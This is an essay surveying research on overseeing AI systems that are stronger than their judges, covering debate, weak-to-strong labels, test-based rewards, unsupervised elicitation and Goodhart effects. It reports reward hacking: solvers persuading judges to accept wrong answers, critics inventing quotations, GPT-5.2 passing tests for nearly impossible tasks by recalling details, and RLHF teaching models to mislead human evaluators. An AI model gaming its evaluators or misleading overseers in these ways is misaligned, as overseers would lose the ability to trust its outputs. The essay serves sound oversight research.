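| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |

The second and third rows show no real effect. In the other three pairs, debate cut judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, and the judges rejected right answers about as often as before. This improvement is useful because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to produce more like it.

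Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. In the consultancy versions, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further argument hardly changed the verdicts, so a single critique would have done as well as a debate.

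The study can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later argued in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps once the judge's capabilities are above a threshold. That threshold can't just be skill at the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles and still gained 14 points. It may depend more on whether the judge can check a specific claim, which all three kinds of help require.

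The gap between the judge and the system probably matters too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated AI systems on an Elo scale, as in chess, and measured how success at four oversight games depends on general ability. They then used the results to calculate what would happen if trusted systems oversaw stronger ones, which in turn became the trusted systems for the next step. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the weaker player about a 9% score, they estimated the following success rates:

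| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the systems being overseen are stronger. The backdoor game is the closest to the payroll program, although a backdoor is harder to find than an accidental bug because whoever plants it is trying to hide it. Debate did far better than the other games, but it still failed almost half the time.

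### Earlier experiments and human judges

Earlier experiments on debate had conflicting results, partly because they gave the judge different kinds of help. Elasky and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues (2024) found clear benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The benefits shrank when the judge could read the text himself, so debate had helped partly by giving him information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried tasks, including mathematics and programming, in which a weak judge could see everything, and found smaller and less consistent gains. The payroll judge is in this second position, because he can see the whole program.

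All the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

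Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. A weighted vote among several people did better still, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

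Debate raised human judges' accuracy from below chance to slightly above it, which barely satisfies the comparison assumption. By the cautious formula for independent labels, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time needs about 260 labels to decide, with a 5% risk of error, which behaviour in a pair is better, and each label would require somebody to read a debate.

### Training on the verdicts

Better labels are useful only if systems learn the right thing from them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, although the training never used the correct answers. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. The experiments did not test whether the debaters got better at solving problems.

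Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and gave a verdict on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that tried to convince the judge the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The model's reward as solver was the share of verdicts in its favour, and its reward as critic was the remaining share.

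The baseline's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell as the solver learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the baseline's peak. The stability is more important than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

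Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two programs and asking which was better. Training went wrong even faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. This counts against the idea that comparing two programs is always easier than judging one. Developers could still compare programs by holding a separate debate about each and preferring the one with more favourable verdicts.

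In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. That may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' study. Replies may be more valuable when the judge can't check the critic's claims, or when training has taught the critic to bluff.

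A further experiment suggests that the judge limited what the critic could achieve. The researchers used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made only slow progress when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent.

### When the smaller questions are also hard

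The payroll judge can finish by running a test. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that every judgement can be reduced to such a clear check. They are concerned with AI systems that do research on the safety of their successors. One question for such research is whether the next system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Some of the smaller questions within it are still difficult, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows about the real one. Experts may disagree about the answer, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

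Bowkis and colleagues also object that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden goal. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false and none of the studies could detect anything, the chance that all ten miss the goal is at least 5%. Debate works best on a chain of deductions, where one false step defeats the argument. Here each study may be sound given its assumptions, and the mistake is in how the judge combines the evidence.

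They accept that splitting a question is still worthwhile if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but think it is unclear how often this is true of safety research. As one remedy, they suggest having an AI system replace a large collection of studies with a few new ones designed to be as informative as possible. People could check these more thoroughly and would have fewer dependencies to untangle. They also propose testing methods on non-experts, using questions that experts can answer, to find out how much the methods improve their judgement.

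The objection is much weaker for programs whose bugs a test can expose. It applies again when the judge asks a broader question, such as whether a program is secure, and ten automated reviews are all positive because they rest on the same misreading of the specification.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

Lechner and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if the judge could settle every debate. The theory shows that a winning argument for the correct answer exists, but not that training will find it. They consider debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides, and who learn his verdict after each debate but never whether the answer was correct.

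In a simple example, a proposer repeatedly answers the same question, which has two possible answers. It can support either answer with one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the opponent says. If the proposer uses the other, the judge adopts the opponent's answer. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and keeps them for as long as it wins.

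Suppose the opponent always agrees with the proposer. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. Because the proposer wins, it has no incentive to change, so it gives the wrong answer forever.

The usual way of scoring debaters, by their worst case, doesn't rule out an opponent that agrees with the proposer. In the worst case, the proposer has an unbeatable argument every time and the opponent loses every debate whatever it does, so agreeing scores as well as any other strategy. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. The opponent then has to contest every claim, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the correct answer.

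In another constructed case, debaters who each try to win can give wrong answers half the time even with the improved scoring, while two who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

They also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. If the best possible learner would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can in some cases lead to a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. When a system learns from ordinary labels one at a time, its error rate can eventually fall to about the share of labels that are wrong, but in a debate it may never fall that far.

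These results concern worst cases, with judges designed to be awkward. The DeepMind experiment shows that a system can learn from debates decided by an unreliable judge, at least in mathematics. But the system needed limits on the critic, and its accuracy levelled off below the level reached by training on correct answers. Lechner and colleagues are therefore right that the ability to check an answer doesn't guarantee successful training, though only experiments can show how often training fails.

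### Use by AI companies

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The DeepMind work doesn't contradict this, because it was an experiment on mathematics problems and Kenton and colleagues call it an early step. Lechner and colleagues write that debate "has been used in training pipelines", but they don't name a product or a company. The claim therefore seems correct about what is documented, but it is weaker evidence about what companies do, since they publish little about how they train their models.

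Companies use AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written. This resembles a critique, but the benefits in the experiments depended on a judge checking what the critic said.

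## The view that the ordering can come from something other than a judge

Critiques, debates and smaller questions all still require a judge to assess something himself. A more radical proposal removes him from the comparison. Training by comparison needs a record of which behaviour in each pair is better, and the calculation is the same whatever produces that record. The record could come from a test, a rule of thumb, a judge much weaker than the system, or the consistency of the system's own answers. If one of these is right often enough, perhaps nobody has to be able to compare the behaviours that matter.

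### Tests and proofs

This view is appealing in the payroll example because a developer can turn the judge's check for double payslips into an automatic test. Program A fails the test and program B passes, so B ranks higher even though nobody has read either program. The developer can then rank the next 10,000 programs just by running the same test on them.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use automatic checks in training. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or compiles its code and runs tests on it, and the result becomes the reward. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can provide the reward. This method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has worked well for mathematics and code.

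This training still depends on comparison. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the algorithm measures it against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the test and score 1, while the rest score 0. Subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure, so training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

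An automatic check can also measure things a judge can't see, such as the torque at a simulated robot's joints, although somebody still has to decide that low torque is worth having.

Many tasks have no such check. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated interactions, where several results may be acceptable and their quality depends on context. They also point out that humans still influence training through the known answer or the tests that come with each task.

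### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench is a set of programming problems that researchers took from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests the model can't see. The original set had many faulty tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

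Even these tests were often wrong, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the audit did not cover the rest.

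In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one.

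A test like this could harm training. Suppose all eight attempts fix the problem, but only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`. The formula above gives that attempt 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, although they are just as good. Running more attempts would only repeat the error, because it is systematic.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

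Some of these tests err in the other direction, by checking so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Such a test cannot distinguish a complete fix from an incomplete one, even if a careful reader of the code could.

A model can also pass the tests without solving the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had passed the tests for 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required and recalled which version of the software had introduced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects'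 histories.

The tests OpenAI audited were meant for measuring models, not training them. Programmers had written most of them to check one particular change, and tests designed for training could be better. But finding the faults took several experienced engineers per task, so automatic checks still require judgement. Their advantage is that one judgement about a test applies to every program run against it. If that judgement is wrong, every program affected by the fault gets the wrong label.

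### A rule that ranks answers unread

Where there is no test, a rule of thumb may be able to rank two answers without anyone reading them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used the rule that the larger of two related language models writes the better answer. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes.

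Geng and colleagues began with a toy test in which quality meant the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about three billion parameters, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. They trained copies of it either to imitate answers with a given number of headings or, using DPO, to prefer answers with one number of headings over answers with another.

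| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two made it write far more than any answer in the data contained. When the same pairs were reversed, it almost stopped writing headings, and when the paired answers did not differ, it hardly changed. The improvement therefore came from the direction of the difference between the answers.

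The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts, with many of the answers coming from much larger models, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 as it was before training by comparison and kept the same prompts. They had one small model write all the preferred answers and an even smaller one write all the rejected answers, and no human or AI judged any of the pairs.

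| Comparisons used to train the 8B model | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Trained model's average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Even answers from the 1.5B model improved the model being trained by about two points, although the 1.5B model scored more than 11 points below it. The result also held for another open model, OLMo 2, which scored 55.0 with the cheap pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own comparisons.

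The size rule did not always pick the better answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the pairs from the two Qwen models, it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels was no better overall, with an average of 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the rule.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger differences in quality between the paired answers generally produced better results, but the gains levelled off once the difference reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training a model to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, even though the 72B model's answers were presumably better. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training made both answers less likely, which does harm when even the rejected answer is much better than what the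 model would write.

Geng and colleagues replaced hundreds of thousands of judgements about answers with a few facts about models, but these gains still owed something to judges. The 8B model had already learned from answers written by people and by GPT-4o. The small models' makers had trained them to follow instructions. And the rule was safe to assume because tests with known answers had shown that the larger Qwen and Llama models were better.

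### How two worse models can improve a better one

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a very simple model, which sorts points into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. The correct plane has a direction $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. A better teacher $c$ and a worse teacher $r$ each label the points, and the student learns to prefer $c$'s labels to $r$'s.

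On average, this training moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The component of this difference along $\theta^*$ is $\cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*)$, which is positive whenever $c$ is more accurate than $r$. Errors that the two teachers share cancel out. Their remaining errors point in other directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these errors are nearly always almost perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little harm at first.

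In one of the paper's examples, the student is 80% accurate and the two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The teachers' cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful part is the difference, 0.28. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

The improvement may be very small, though. If the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues in the same direction indefinitely, its accuracy falls to about 57%, which is below both teachers. The proof therefore helps to explain why the method can work, but not why the language model gained six points. The method also requires somebody to stop the training in time. In the toy test, the model that wrote 81 headings had been trained too far and had learned to make nearly every word a heading.

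### Labels from a weaker judge

A judge who is too weak to label hard cases reliably may still be useful if the system learns the standard behind his labels without learning his mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small AI model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

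Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. If it had copied all of the small model's mistakes, it would have recovered none of the gap.

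On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied its labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that encouraged confident predictions, which makes it easier for the large model to disagree with a weak label. These results are better evidence than results with random labelling errors would be, because a weak model's mistakes depend on the example and tend to recur.

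The results were much worse for reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for systems far more capable than people, and presented their methods as a proof of concept.

They also describe two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future system will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it could easily learn to reproduce human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had no easy way to imitate a small model. GPT-4's training text also included human answers to tasks like these, but there are no such answers for tasks that no person can do.

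In later work on easy-to-hard generalisation, the judge labels only cases that he can judge reliably, and developers hope the system applies the same standard to harder ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using only labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70B model, the classifier ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, even though the two tasks have little in common. With an 8B model, it did so 67% of the time.

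### The model's own consistency

Collin Burns and Jan Leike, two of the researchers on the 2023 study, later worked on a method that uses no weak labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model trained on a vast amount of text already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, but needs to be shown which one to apply. Perhaps the model's own answers can do this.

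Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together. For each example, it hides the label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and measures how probable the model finds the hidden one. If $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label and $D$ the whole labelled set, the score for a set of labels is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \text{ without example } i\big) - I(D)$$

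where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty, the method may give every example the same label, since those labels are easy to predict from one another.

For example, four statements might claim that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true are consistent and fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The opposite labels are also consistent, so the method prefers the first set only because of what the model has learned about the word.

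Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It resolves any contradictions, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

A model trained on its own labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. When picking the more helpful and harmless of two answers, it was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also chose a task they knew models did better than people, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. Human judges were right 60% of the time, while the model was right about 80% of the time whether trained on its own labels or correct ones.

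They then built an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers labelled by their method, and used it to train the assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic had used for Claude 4 Opus, so they show agreement with an existing standard of quality, not that the assistant was better.

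Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They made pairs of poems for an imagined reader who likes poems about the sun, so the better poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include this preference. So a person with an unusual preference still has to tell the system about it.

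### Tests of where consistency fails

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, looked for simpler explanations of these results. Showing the models a few examples with random labels was alone enough to close between 53% and 93% of the gap between their performance with no examples and with many correct ones. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples and removing contradictions closed between 83% and 100% of it. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from showing the model what sort of question it had to answer.

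Unsupervised methods also stopped matching correct labels when there was more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. The researchers did not test the original method at this size. They explain this by saying that small training sets bring out what a model has already learned, while large ones probably teach it something new.

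They also found that one of the original tests, on common misconceptions, leaked information about the correct answers. The test's consistency rule required answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could determine the labels of the others.

In an attempt to reproduce the method on pairs of assistant answers, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped it at 75%, but the method is meant for people who don't have them.

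Canavan and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding difficulties they expect in real use. In one experiment, they added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Almost all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, apparently because the leaning was more prominent to the model.

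The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the examples belonged to one class. Most code that an AI system writes will be harmless, so a set of unlabelled examples may contain little or no malicious code. When 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The classifier trained on comparing numbers was unaffected because it didn't use these examples. Finally, when Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the problems.

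Some of these tasks are artificial, and the study did not test weak-to-strong methods or any method that retrains the whole model. But it shows that agreement among a model's answers is a poor substitute for a judge when the answers could be consistent about the wrong thing, such as which party they favour.

### Somebody has to know the direction

The reversed pairs in the headings experiment contained the same answers as the originals, and nothing in those answers showed which order was right. Training produced 1.1 headings with one order and 81.1 with the other. Geng and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with ordinary answers. An 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when they trained it to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the preference.

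The same problem appears in some unsupervised methods that read a model's internal activity. They can find a line that separates true statements from false ones without identifying which side is true. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide which side was true in their experiments. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of several such methods, describes the search for consistent answers as unsupervised but the full training process as semi-supervised.

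It can take very few verdicts to find out whether a rule or its reverse picks the better behaviour. If a rule is right on 80% of pairs, seven careful verdicts on random pairs are enough to tell it from its reverse with less than a 5% risk of error. This is the best argument for the view, because a judge who can manage only seven comparisons, even if each takes a month, could direct training on hundreds of thousands.

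But seven verdicts show only that the rule is right on average. A larger model might write better answers to most questions and more convincing wrong answers to hard ones. Somebody would need careful verdicts on the hard questions to find that out. If nobody can give them, nobody can discover the mistake from the labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method for catching illegal behaviour that people wouldn't notice could fail unnoticed in this way until the failure became a catastrophe.

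Checking the final system instead of the rule has the same limitation. Geng and colleagues could tell their training worked because they had 11 tests with established ways of scoring the answers. Wen and colleagues say people still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended, and suggest using scalable oversight to do it. Yang and colleagues expect people to keep setting objectives and safety limits and doing independent audits, even when they no longer evaluate each behaviour.

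A rule can also be right for the answers somebody checks and wrong for those that training later produces. Adding a third heading to a long answer with two might well improve it, and a careful judge would confirm this. The same judge would reject an answer in which nearly every word was a heading, but by then the training would have followed his preference far beyond the cases he had checked.

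## Whether a judge's errors stay random once a system is trained on them

Any judge can see that something is wrong with an answer made almost entirely of headings, so new labels can correct that fault. The problem is worse if training moves a system towards behaviours that the judge gets wrong, because new labels then reward the fault. People who think only data and effort limit training and people who think some limits are fundamental disagree mainly about how often this happens.

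More labels help only where the judge does better than chance. If he still does so on whatever the system learns to do, developers can make up for his errors by buying more labels. But training may keep producing behaviours he can't judge better than chance, and then his accuracy at the start is a poor guide to his accuracy at the end.

### Selection favours overrated behaviours

Training makes highly rated behaviours more common, and a behaviour can get a high rating either by being good or by being overrated. In a simple version of training, a system produces 100 behaviours and the judge picks the one he rates highest. Suppose his rating of each is $j = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is an independent error, and both are normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This judge correctly identifies the better behaviour in 75% of random pairs.

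The highest of 100 draws from such a distribution averages 2.5, so a perfect judge would pick a behaviour with an expected quality of 2.5. The real judge's impressions are more spread out, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the highest of them averages 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that figure is quality:

$$E[q \mid j] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, j = \frac{1}{2} \times 3.55 \approx 1.8$$

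The other half is error. The judge's errors average zero across all 100 behaviours, but the winner's error averages 1.8, so errors that were random overall have become systematic among the selected behaviours.

This affects later comparisons. Suppose the system produces a behaviour with a true quality of 2.5, which is 0.7 better than the average winner. The judge will prefer the new behaviour to a winner he rates at 3.55 only if he overrates the new one by more than 1.05, which happens about 15% of the time.

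Still, 1.8 is much better than 0. The judge in this example overrates the behaviours he picks, but picking helps, and it helps more when he has more behaviours to pick from. So defenders of the fundamental-limit view have to show that the errors cancel this gain, not just that selection makes them systematic.

Whether a second judge would catch an error also depends on whether it came from the first judge or from the behaviour itself. If the first judge overrated the winner because he was distracted, a second judge will rate it at 1.8 on average, and the developers will discover the mistake. If he overrated it because of its confident tone, the second judge may well rate it at 3.55 too. Pooling labels from several judges removes most of the errors caused by distraction, so the errors that training can exploit are mainly those that judges share.

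### When rare errors are very large

The gain from selection depends on how common extreme errors are. An error of 10 standard deviations practically never happens with a normal distribution, whereas very large errors are rare but not negligible with a heavy-tailed one.

For example, let errors in either direction be equally likely, and let the chance of an error larger than $x$ be $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The largest overrating is then typically about 8 among 100 behaviours and 850 among a million, while the best true quality rises only from 2.5 to 4.9. The judge ends up picking the behaviour with the largest error, and its quality is close to average. The table gives the expected true quality of his pick:

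| Behaviours to choose from | Perfect judge | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The heavy-tailed errors in this example are also larger in general, but the gain disappears because of their tails. Normal errors three times as large would reduce the gain to 0.8 with 100 behaviours, but it would still grow to 1.5 with a million.

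Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Suppose developers keep only behaviours that score above some threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining behaviours falls back to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

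The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not solve the problem. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy can behave like the starting model 99.9% of the time and produce outputs that the judge overrates by more than 10,000 the rest of the time. This raises its average score by about 20 with a drift of only 0.01 by the standard measure. With normally distributed errors, the same rise would require a drift of 100. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score with as little drift as one likes while being no better than the starting model. They add that training won't necessarily find such a policy.

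The researchers also tested whether real reward models have this problem. When one of them scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring texts found one that scored only about two points above the average. That text was so improbable that a language model producing it 1% of the time would have a drift of 13. This suggests that errors in those reward models are light-tailed, although the researchers measured the scores and not the errors.

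Limiting the score would prevent a few extreme cases from dominating the average. But it would not change how the judge ranks behaviours, so the one he ranks highest out of a million would still be one he greatly overrates.

Whether errors are independent of quality may matter more than how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not independent of quality. A system with limited space or effort may have to choose between being right and seeming right, in which case the judge overrates worse behaviours more. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and each point of quality lost adds 1.2 points of overrating on average. The best-looking of 100 behaviours then has an expected quality of −0.3, which is worse than a random pick.

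Such a judge would be wrong on 54% of random pairs, so a check before training could expose him. A judge is harder to protect against if he passes that check and meets this kind of behaviour only after training has made it common.

### Judges before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this change in human judges. They distinguished three rewards. The first is correctness, measured against answers that several people agreed on without a time limit, or by a full set of program tests. The second is the judges' approval. The third is the reward used in training, an automatic substitute for the judges. They hypothesised that training a system on this substitute would increase the judges' approval without making the system more correct.

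In one task, a language model with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers used two training rewards, one from a reward model that imitated people's ratings of such arguments and the other from a reward model fitted to users' general preferences between chatbot answers.

In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each. A pilot study had found that judges usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another.

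Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers could consult the passage and the students could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them.

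| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

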